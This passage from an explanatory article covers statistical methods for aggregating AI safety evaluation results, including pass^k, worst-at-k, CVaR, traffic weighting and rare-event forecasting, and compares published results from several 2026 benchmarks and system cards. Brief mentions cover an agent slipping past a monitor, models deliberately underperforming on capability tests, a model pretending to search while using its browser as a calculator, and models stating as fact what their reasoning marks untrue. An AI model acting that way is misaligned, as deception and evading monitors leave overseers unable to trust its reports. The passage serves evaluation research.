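B does much better than A because its failures are concentrated. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when the success rate varies, pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k, and that a large gap between the two is a warning against treating the runs as independent trials with one common rate. The gap can be very large in real tests. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. A run passed only if the final records contained the right changes and no extra ones.

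| Model | Average over single runs | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same success rate on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%. Its actual pass^20 is far higher, so there must be many tasks that it almost never gets wrong. Kimi-K3 trails it by 9 points on single runs and by 30 points on pass^20, so a buyer who compared only single-run averages would miss most of the difference.

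*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev et al., 2026) applies the same metric to security. Its agents handle email, customer records and computing resources while encountering documents, notes or tools designed to mislead them, and a run succeeds only if the agent breaks none of the task's security rules. The average success rate fell from 72.2% for one run to 59.6% for five. Agents resisted attempts to misuse computing resources more often than poisoned emails in single runs (58.4% against 51.5%), but less often over five runs (39.9% against 42.9%). The agents ran on deterministic settings, and the variation came from a language model that played the user. The five runs therefore test how an agent copes with different user behaviour, as well as whether it behaves consistently.

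The estimator assumes that one run does not affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Li and colleagues reset the records before each attempt. An agent in ordinary use that cancels the wrong booking on Monday must work with the damaged records on Tuesday, so pass^k from a test with resets may overstate reliability over a week of use.

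pass^k also favours a system that always fails the same people. B's 90% means that nine in ten users with one recurring request never get a harmful answer and the tenth always does. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, a test of agents that audit patient records, report a second figure that exposes this. They count the cases on which all k runs agree, right or wrong, and subtract pass^k. What remains is the share of cases on which the system repeats an error. For B it is 10%, and for A at k = 20 it is practically zero.

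Another remedy is to require success on several prompts together. A person who sends all ten prompts once gets ten safe answers 35% of the time from A and never from B. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of rule to a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers each variant correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in a row. The researchers estimate the chance of passing a family from six runs per question.

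| Average for the five best models | Score |
|---|---|
| One question, one try | 96.9% |
| One question, four tries, all correct | 95.5% |
| Four variants, four tries each, all correct | 85.8% |

The five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. Repeating a question lowered their scores by little more than a point on average, and adding the three variants lowered them by almost ten. An evaluator who only reran the same wording would have missed most of the drop. The stricter rule also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind over 16 tries.

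Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to make some earlier model fail, so 85.8% does not estimate reliability on everyday requests. People also get some of them wrong. Four human raters each tried one question from every family, and all four were right in 86 of the 136 families. The scoring also counts a refusal as a failure, which is reasonable for harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of runs, but this lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. In a test of harmful requests, refusing would have raised its pass^k.

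### The worst of several answers

pass^k needs a verdict of success or failure, but medical advice can be good, mediocre or dangerous. Worst-at-k is the expected lowest quality score among k answers to the same prompt. An evaluator collects n answers, orders their scores from worst to best as s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, and computes:

worst-at-k = [C(n − 1, k − 1) · s₁ + C(n − 2, k − 1) · s₂ + … + C(k − 1, k − 1) · sₙ₋ₖ₊₁] / C(n, k)

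Each coefficient counts the groups of k answers in which that score is the lowest. Suppose eight of ten answers score 0.9, one scores 0.5 and one scores 0.2. The mean is 0.79, worst-at-2 is 0.69, worst-at-5 is 0.44 and worst-at-10 is 0.2. If every score is 0 or 1, worst-at-k equals pass^k.

OpenAI included a test of this kind in HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of 5,000 realistic medical conversations, which 262 doctors helped to write. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the model o3 scored 0.60 on average and the older GPT-4o scored 0.32. The worst-case test measures the quality of a model's least helpful response. OpenAI reported major improvements on this test too, but acknowledged that work remained. Models with the same average can have very different worst-case scores. A model that scores 0.6 every time has a worst-at-10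 of 0.6, while one that scores 1 on 60% of its answers and 0 on the rest, at random, has a worst-at-10 of 0.006.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, built on HealthBench's approach and published clearer figures. They had six models answer each of 60 clinical cases ten times. By k = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third, and those of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 fell by two thirds. DeepSeek-R1 ended at about 0.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended lowest, below 0.1, but this is weak evidence about its consistency. Worst-at-k is low both for a model that varies and for one that is steadily poor, and Claude averaged no more than 0.37 on any of the benchmark's 30 criteria.

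The comparison has other weaknesses. The company that makes MedGPT employs the paper's first author, and DeepSeek-R1 was both the judge and one of the models being compared. A judge's random errors also lower worst-at-k, much as small samples make a model's worst category look worse than it is. If every answer deserved 0.8 and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, worst-at-10 would be about 0.65. Averaging several scores for each answer before taking the worst would reduce this effect.

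A newer dental study, *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), found that worst-at-k fell for every model as k rose from 1 to 10. A fall is expected, because a larger group of answers cannot have a higher expected minimum. The fall was smallest on multiple-choice questions and steepest in conversations of several turns, where models failed to ask for information or lost track of the case. A reliability figure from exam questions would therefore be a poor guide to how reliably a chatbot interviews patients.

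### When the developer picks the answer

A developer can generate n answers to every request, score them for safety, and show only the safest. If the scoring is perfect and the system must always show an answer, the user sees a harmful one only when all n are harmful. The failure rate is then the average of pⁿ over prompts, where p is a prompt's rate of harmful answers. With five candidates, A's failure rate falls from 10% to 0.001% because p is 10% for every prompt, while B's stays the same because each of its prompts produces either only harmful answers or none.

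Real judges make mistakes, and most products can withhold an answer. Suppose the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and errs independently on each candidate. The software shows the first candidate the judge clears, or an apology if the judge clears none.

| Set-up | A: harmful answer shown | A: nothing shown | B: harmful answer shown | B: nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
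| No judge | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| One candidate | 2.0% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Up to five candidates | 2.3% | Less than 0.01% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

Going from one candidate to five almost eliminates A's needless apologies but makes A slightly less safe. For B, it more than triples the harm. Every candidate for B's bad prompt is harmful, so each retry gives the judge another chance to approve a harmful response by mistake. If the judge always caught all five candidates or missed all five, B's harm rate would stay at 2.0%. A developer who tunes the number of candidates on an assistant like A could therefore make a product worse on the prompts where the model is weakest.

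The criterion for "best" matters as much as the number of candidates. A developer who uses a judge that rewards compliance to pick the most helpful answer could select a harmful candidate whenever there is one. With five candidates, A would then show a harmful answer 41.0% of the time.

A score from a system with selection applies to the combination of model, judge, number of candidates and fallback. A business that buys access to the model without the judge, or anyone who runs the model's weights on their own computer, gets A's 10% rate of harm rather than the chatbot's published 2.3%. Conversely, a test of the bare model overstates how often the chatbot's users see harm. Even at the 2.3% rate, an attacker who sends a request to the five-candidate version of A 20 times has a 37% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 87.8% for the bare model.

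Results carry over just as poorly when other settings change. Kelly and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 with different amounts of reasoning before each answer. Its chance of getting all 16 answers right was 67.6% at the highest setting and 35.3% at a low setting, which a developer might choose to save money. If a developer publishes the rates for both the bare model and the product, and states the settings for each, buyers can find the figure for what they are buying.

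### When the evaluator looks for a dangerous ability

Evaluators testing whether a model can write a working cyberattack have reason to count its best run, since an attacker needs only one success. This is the hit@k rule, which researchers who test useful abilities call pass@k. Kelly and colleagues describe it as a measure of the "ceiling" of what a model can do.

The business tasks of Li and colleagues show that a model's best result over many runs can be far above its ordinary performance. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once in 20 runs on 89.4% of tasks, compared with 51.7% for a single run and 10.9% for all 20. If the tasks had been steps in an attack, 89.4% would have been the cautious figure to report. In an advertisement for an office assistant, the same figure would make the product look more reliable than it is, because a customer who needs one refund processed does not get 20 tries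 and may not notice which ones failed.

Overestimating a danger harms the developer, which spends money on safeguards it did not need, whereas overestimating usefulness harms customers, who rely on work that fails. Yet a developer has a commercial interest in reporting the best run in advertising and the typical run in safety tests. Stating the number of runs beside every figure makes it easy to spot a developer switching between the two.

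Counting only the best run assumes that the attacker can tell which run is best. *τ-bench* associates pass@k with tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can verify a solution. A criminal can check an exploit by running it. Someone with 20 different recipes for a toxin may have no safe or cheap way to find the one that works, and if they can try only one, the average success rate is closer to their real chance of success. The best-run figure is then an upper limit on that chance, which may still be the right basis for a decision if the harm would be catastrophic.

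Under this rule, a model can pass some tests by luck. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, so best-run counting makes sense only for tasks that are very hard to complete by accident. Some dangerous abilities also require consistency. If an agent has to get past a monitor 20 times without raising an alarm, and has a 90% chance each time, it will get through all 20 only 12.2% of the time. The best run would greatly overstate the agent's ability to do this, and pass^20 would be the better measure. If a single undetected action could do the damage, the best run would be the right one to count.

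A safety framework that requires stronger safeguards once a model "can" do something dangerous needs to specify how many tries the model gets. A model with no successes in 20 runs could still have a true success rate of 5%, and an attacker with 100 independent tries would then have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

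## Combining prompts and users into one rate

After measuring a failure rate for each prompt, evaluators usually average the rates. The average matches the failure rate users experience only if the test contains each kind of request in the proportion users make it. It measures total harm only if every failure does the same damage. Safety tests rarely meet either condition, because evaluators tend to choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble.

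### Test prompts and real traffic

OpenAI has published failure rates for the same models on difficult prompts and on ordinary traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compare the company's "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, with a sample of ChatGPT use. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, where a turn is one reply by the assistant:

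| Disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on violence as on sexual content, but in real use, sexual content failures were eight times as common as violence failures. The two failure rates can also move in opposite directions between models. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the challenging prompts but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns in real use.

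OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on challenging prompts do not represent average traffic, and it also forecasts rates for real traffic. The blogger thezvi welcomes this change in *GPT-5.6*, arguing that it matters little if someone can jailbreak a model into hateful statements as long as hateful outputs are rare in practice. That argument is reasonable for harms that add up over many small incidents, but it is poor when applied to instructions that could help one person kill thousands, because a rare request can then matter more than all the others.

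To forecast real rates before a release, Williams and colleagues take recent conversations, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. An automated grader then labels the new replies. Nobody has to choose traffic weights, because each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as users make it.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Among the types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in seven. But the simulation was not clearly more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave just like GPT-5.2, and did better in only 11 of 20 categories. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which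 a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2.

Outside researchers have no access to these private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Weights based on WildChat are a rough but usable substitute for OpenAI's own data, at least for chat. Williams and colleagues did not test whether these weights work for other companies' models.

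### Five ways to weight the same results

Traffic weighting still counts an insult and a dangerous reply to a suicidal user as one failure each. In this invented example, two assistants, G and H, receive three types of request:

| Type of request | Share of traffic | Harm per failure | G's failure rate | H's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 90% | 1 | 1% | 3% |
| Fraud | 9% | 5 | 2% | 2% |
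| Self-harm | 1% | 100 | 6% | 1% |

The ranking depends on how the evaluator combines the three rates:

| Rule | G | H | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each type | 3.0% | 2.0% | H |
| Traffic weights | 1.1% | 2.9% | G |
| Traffic and severity weights, harm per 100 requests | 7.8 | 4.6 | H |
| Worst group | 6.0% | 3.0% | H |
| CVaR, worst 5% of traffic | 2.8% | 3.0% | G |

Traffic weights give a factual measure of how often the assistant fails. Severity weights add a value judgment, but they make it easy to see what a disagreement is about. For example, H does less total harm than G if and only if a self-harm failure is more than 36 times as bad as a harassment failure.

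The worst-group rule ignores traffic and severity. Zhang and colleagues trace it to research on training models that work well for every known subgroup. Its main appeal is fairness. People who ask about self-harm make up 1% of G's traffic, so even a 6% failure rate for them adds only 0.06 percentage points to the traffic-weighted average. The groups can also consist of users, such as teenagers or speakers of a particular language. But someone has to define the groups first, and the rule doesn't protect a group that nobody thought of.

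CVaR averages over the requests with the highest failure rates, so it does not require named groups, but it does require choosing the size of the tail. At 5%, the tail for G contains all the self-harm requests and some of the fraud requests, whose lower failure rates reduce the average. With a tail below 4%, H would rank as safer.

### SHARP's ranking by the worst 5% of prompts

SHARP, the social-harm benchmark from January 2026, applies CVaR to prompts. Abhishek and colleagues gave eleven models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) assessed each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the judges' scores by log-sum-exp, their name for the entropic formula, which gave four harm scores between 0 and 1 for each response. They then joined the four scores with a product formula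 and took a logarithm:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

L = −ln(1 − H)

A response that scores 0.5 in all four dimensions has an H of 0.94 and an L of 2.8. One that scores 0.9 in a single dimension and zero in the others has an H of 0.90 and an L of 2.3, so SHARP scores four moderate problems as worse than this severe one. L uses a logarithm because H values for the worst responses bunch near 1, which makes models hard to distinguish. A model's final score is the average L over its worst 5% of prompts.

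Two of the models change places when CVaR replaces the mean. Lower scores are safer, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Mean of L | CVaR of L, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (0.40 to 0.52) | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (0.39 to 0.52) | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) |

Abhishek and colleagues suggest that buyers set a limit on CVaR and exclude every model above it. A CVaR limit of 3.6 would exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet and admit Gemini 1.5 Pro, while a limit of 0.455 on the mean would do the reverse.

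This is the only one of 55 pairs whose order changes. The paper's example of a "decision flip", gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, ranks seventh and eighth under both rules. In the published results, CVaR doubles only between models whose means differ by a factor of almost three or more, although the abstract reports more than twofold differences in tail risk between models with similar averages. The choice of judges affected the ranking more than the choice between mean and CVaR did. The reported rank correlations imply that removing either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed three pairs.

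The CVaR figures are also fragile, because 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45, and each model answered each prompt once. A response with the maximum harm score in one dimension has an L of at least 13.8, the most that a single dimension can add under the researchers' formula. Averaged over 45 prompts, that response contributes 0.31 to the CVaR, more than the 0.28 gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

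The confidence intervals for those two models overlap on both measures, but the difference between the models may still be real. All the models answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison is more sensitive than checking whether the intervals overlap. Using paired comparisons, the researchers could distinguish 44 of the 55 pairs by CVaR. The pair in the table is not among the six they list as most ambiguous, but they recommend sorting models into broad tiers of risk rather than trusting the exact order.

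Abhishek and colleagues describe the harm scores as meaningful mainly for their order, so averaging them raises the same problem as averaging garak's grades. They also acknowledge that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. A score of 0.5 does not mean that a response has a 50% chance of hurting someone, so a CVaR of 3.50 cannot be converted into a number of injuries or complaints.

The product formula treats the four dimensions as independent, although their average correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 across models, so it can count the same harm more than once. The researchers defend the formula by noting that the correlations were much lower among the worst 5% of prompts. But choosing prompts by their total score by itself lowers the correlations, because a prompt with a low score in one dimension needs high scores in others to get into the worst 5%.

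### From rates to numbers of people

A small failure rate can still produce many failures. If 0.01% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful and it has 10 million conversations a day, it produces 1,000 harmful conversations a day, or 365,000 a year. If failures are independent, a person who has 1,000 conversations a year has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one harmful conversation.

The same calculation works for the rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to OpenAI's latest official figure, cited in Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*.

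| Type of failure | Rate per 100,000 turns | Failures a day in 2.5 billion turns | Chance of at least one in 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 92,500 | 3.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 307,500 | 11.6% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 1.6 million | 47.0% |
| Stating as fact what the model's reasoning marks as untrue | 322.3 | 8.1 million | 96.0% |

The daily figures show the scale of the problem, but they overstate GPT-5.4's part in it because other models wrote many of ChatGPT's replies. If GPT-5.4 wrote 1% of those replies, the first row's figure would fall to 925 a day. The sample used to calculate the rates also excluded business customers, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. An automated grader labeled the replies, and if it wrongly flagged 0.004% of the harmless ones, false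 alarms alone could account for the whole self-harm rate.

A thousand turns a year is not heavy use. Panto, a software vendor citing an OpenAI research paper, reports that 700 million ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that rate, the average user sends about 1,340 messages a year.

The last column unrealistically assumes that all users run the same risk. Someone who never asks for sexual content is much less likely to receive it than someone who asks every day. The rate per turn also does not measure how many people are affected. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each, and ten of the 10,000 conversations are harmful. The rate per conversation is 0.1% whether ten people have one harmful conversation each or one person has all ten, but the share of users affected is 1% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. The second case could be more serious if repeated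 exposure makes the harm worse, as it might for someone with delusions. Developers who can link conversations to accounts could report both the rate per conversation and the share of users affected.

Counts can also change how a small difference looks. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of turns, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. It judged that the absolute rate remained low and that the model met its safety standard. The increase amounts to about 2,000 more violations per 10 million turns. OpenAI also forecast that harmful responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, or by about 1,000 per 10 million turns. Whether the two changes together are an improvement depends on how bad each kind of failure is, which the rates do not measure.

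### What a test without failures can rule out

The upper bounds given earlier for tests without a failure come from one formula. At 95% confidence, the bound is the failure rate p at which n independent outputs would all be harmless only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures a day still possible in 10 million outputs |
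|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

To be 95% confident that a system causes at most one failure a day, an evaluator needs to test it on three days' worth of traffic without seeing a failure. Few evaluators can run that many tests on a popular chatbot before its release.

The bound holds only for independent trials drawn from the same mix of requests that users will send. If an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each, the bound on the share of all prompts that reliably cause a failure is still about 3/1,000. The bound also rises if the judge misses harmful outputs, to about 3.75/n when it catches 80% of them.

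New kinds of failure are harder to rule out because an auditor has to notice them first. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for types of misaligned behaviour that were not on their list and found none. The 3/n formula would give an upper bound of 0.0004%, but they claimed only that no new type was more common than 0.00286%. They assumed that their audit would need at least ten examples to recognise a new type, and they allowed for up to ten such types. At 10 million turns a day, a behaviour just below their limit could still occur about 286 times a day.

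OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. A failure that never appeared in that many tasks could still happen as often as once in every 18,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

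### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to get past the 3/n limit by measuring more than whether each output was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts with each prompt's failure rate, which it calls the elicitation probability. Even when every sampled answer is harmless, one prompt may have a failure rate of one in a thousand and another one in a billion. The highest rates in a small test help predict how high the rates will go in a larger set of prompts.

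Let Q(n) be the failure rate that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Drawing on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n:

−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−b)

The method estimates C and b from the ten highest rates in the test and uses the curve to predict Q for much larger n. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure rate of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. One prompt in 10,000 should therefore have a rate of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a rate of at least 1.7%. This method predicts the effect of testing more prompts, unlike the beta-binomial method described earlier, which predicts the effect of more attempts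 on the same prompts.

The researchers use the curve to forecast three quantities, each with its own aggregation rule. Worst-query risk is the maximum failure rate over n prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk uses an any-of rule and is the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one answer. Like hit@k, it can be high even if each answer is almost certain to be safe.

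In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this with four Claude models. For comparison, they fitted a simpler log-normal curve to all the test scores.

| | Extreme-value method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
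| Typical error in worst-query risk (average on a log scale) | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 320 |

A minority of very bad forecasts raises the average error to a factor of 50. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. A developer could use them to decide where to test further, though hardly to certify that a model is safe. The extreme-value method made fewer underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates.

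Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from a model's internal probabilities without repeated sampling. Other wordings could be equally harmful, so this probability understates the risk. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key words. The typical error was only a factor of about 1.5, but these failure rates were much higher and therefore easier to predict.

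The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that users do not adapt to the model. It also depends on ten data points, so an unusual test set can distort the whole curve. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the curve a million-fold, and no experiment shows that it keeps its shape that far.

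Other methods produce rare failures on purpose and then correct for having done so. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt such techniques from statistical physics and computational chemistry. One of them, importance sampling, draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often. Each harmful output then counts as:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

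If the altered model produces a certain failure 1,000 times as often as the original, each example of that failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this idea to language models and describes its main danger, under-coverage. Suppose half of the original model's failures involve fraud and half involve threats, but the altered model almost never makes threats. Most samples will contain no threats, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. When a threat does appear, its large weight can push the estimate far above the true rate.

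Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of an altered one. While the model is writing, they use signals from inside it to identify unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and move more of the sampling budget to them. In weighted-ensemble methods, when an unfinished answer is split into two copies, each copy gets half of its weight, so the extra sampling does not inflate the estimated rate.

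A related approach breaks a rare event into stages. If an output must pass six stages to become harmful, and each has a 10% chance given the one before, the overall probability is one in a million. An evaluator can still estimate each stage from a modest number of samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such stages to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The paper also proposes a scoring method under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Underestimates can hide real failures, and overestimates can lead auditors to investigate problems that hardly ever occur.

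An exact estimate for one mix of prompts can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a certain request always produces a harmful answer, and one message in a billion contains it. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the model gives two or three harmful answers daily. If someone posts the request online and its share rises to one in a million, the same model will give 2,500 a day.

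## Matching the rule to the deployment claim

A safety score describes a test, but people usually publish it to support a deployment claim, which is a statement about how a system will behave in use. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that people often confuse when comparing attacks. A description reports what happened in the test, such as one attack succeeding on 65% of goals and another on 40%. An inference says that the first attack would also do better on other goals, and it depends on the sample. An evaluation says that the first attack is superior, and it depends on whether the test estimated a good measure of superiority. More data can strengthen the inference, but it cannot fix the evaluation if the test measured the wrong quantity.

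The aggregation rule determines that quantity, so different claims need different rules:

| Deployment claim | Rule that supports it | Most serious objection |
|---|---|---|
| "This output is safe to show" | Any-of over pieces, with a cut-off set for length | Long texts get a more lenient cut-off |
| "An ordinary user rarely meets harm" | Traffic-weighted per-sample rate, with the number of outputs | Harm can build up in one person over many replies |
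| "An attacker with k tries will usually fail" | hit@k | Attackers learn from their failures |
| "The model lacks this ability" | Best run under strong effort | Further training might produce the ability |
| "The agent can run unattended" | pass^k | It treats a harmless failure and a disaster alike |
| "No kind of harm is neglected" | Worst category, with its uncertainty | Large gains elsewhere might be worth more |
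| "The new version is no worse" | Paired differences in each category | A small test will miss real differences |
| "Catastrophe is ruled out" | No sampling rule alone | No developer could ever prove the claim |

### Outputs, users and attackers

One usable phishing email makes a reply unsafe to show, even if the rest is harmless, so an output filter needs an any-of rule. To keep the same false-alarm rate at every length, its operator has to set a stricter cut-off for flagging longer texts. The filter might then block a borderline passage in a short reply but show it in a long one, and attackers could exploit this by asking for long answers. A safer option is to use the short-text cut-off for all replies and send the extra flagged ones to a slower, more accurate judge.

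An ordinary user's risk depends on what people ask, so the rate needs traffic weights, but it still scores each output alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over months of separate chats, ChatGPT had given harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. A per-output rate would count this history as a few failures among billions of replies, and could miss replies that were harmful only as part of the pattern. A developer making a claim about users should also score whole histories for a sample of accounts.

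For attackers, evaluators should base k on a description of the attacker rather than on their own budget. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers one such description. Its safety chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines one type of attacker as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The definition covers attacks on a developer's own security, but evaluators could describe jailbreakers in the same way. If each attempt cost one cent, €1 million would pay for 100 million attempts. Attackers with that much time would also learn from their failures, so months of testing by skilled people would be better evidence about them than a larger k.

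### Ability and reliability

A single success disproves the claim that a model lacks an ability, so evaluators should count the best run and try hard to get a success. The Code commits developers to draw out a model's abilities with strong methods, such as extra computing power, better tools and further training, and to at least match the skill of likely misusers. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Without such effort, a failure may only mean that the testers gave up early or that the model deliberately underperformed.

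Milletarì and Kundu point out that the chance of at least one success in k runs describes the model as it is, and neither predicts nor bounds what the model could do after further training, no matter how many runs are made. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further. Evaluators can train the model during the test, but later attackers may have better methods. A deployment claim is therefore easier to defend if it includes the effort and the date, for example that a team of ten specialists, using the best methods available in June, could not get the model to complete the task.

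Models can rank very differently on ability and reliability, even when both are measured from the same runs. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once in 20 runs on 93.9% of tasks, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats pass^k as the measure of readiness for agents that work without supervision. In practice, k is the number of tasks between human checks. If a manager reviews the agent's work once a week and the agent handles 200 independent tasks a week, a 99% chance of an error-free week requires a failure rate of about 0.005% per task.

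That calculation assumes a different task each time, whereas pass^k repeats one task. Claude Opus 5's pass^20 of 47.5% is therefore relevant to a firm that keeps giving it the same task, but not to one that gives it 20 different tasks.

pass^k also ignores what happens when an agent fails. An agent that stops and asks for help is safer than one that pays the wrong supplier, even if both fail equally often. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a narrower claim for banks, which is that an agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, on stated work, with stated permissions and controls. Missing a minimum safety standard blocks the claim even if average performance is high. If an agent acts without approval, software must block any action outside its permitted range, and the system needs a tested safe state to fall back on.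 *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether repeated runs take similar steps and cost similar amounts, since an agent that works differently each time is harder to audit.

### Neglected harms, new versions and catastrophe

An evaluator who claims that no kind of harm is neglected has to report the worst category, because an average can hide it. *Open Problems* describes a principle sometimes used in conventional risk management, "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk can be acceptable if equal or greater reductions in other risks offset it. By that standard, a model that gets slightly worse on fraud and much better on self-harm may be an improvement. The principle suits a claim about total risk but not one about neglect, because better answers about self-harm do not help victims of fraud.

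Comparisons between versions should use the same prompts. Suppose an old version fails on 40 of 1,000 fraud prompts and a new one fails on 55. If the evaluator treats these as unrelated samples, the difference is 1.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.95, which could easily be chance. But if both versions fail on 35 of the same prompts, the new version has fixed five failures and introduced 20. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies a paired test to the number of successes on each task, which can detect an agent improving from one success to two before it becomes fully reliable. An average stays the same when a new version introduces as many failures as it fixes. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* recommends also reporting how individual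 items changed, along with the harmful tail.

To show that a new version is no worse, the evaluator has to set a margin first, such as half a percentage point, and then show that any decline is smaller. Finding no significant difference is not enough. Testing many categories also produces false alarms. If the evaluator tests each of ten independent categories for a decline at the 5% level, an unchanged model has about a 40% chance of failing at least one test.

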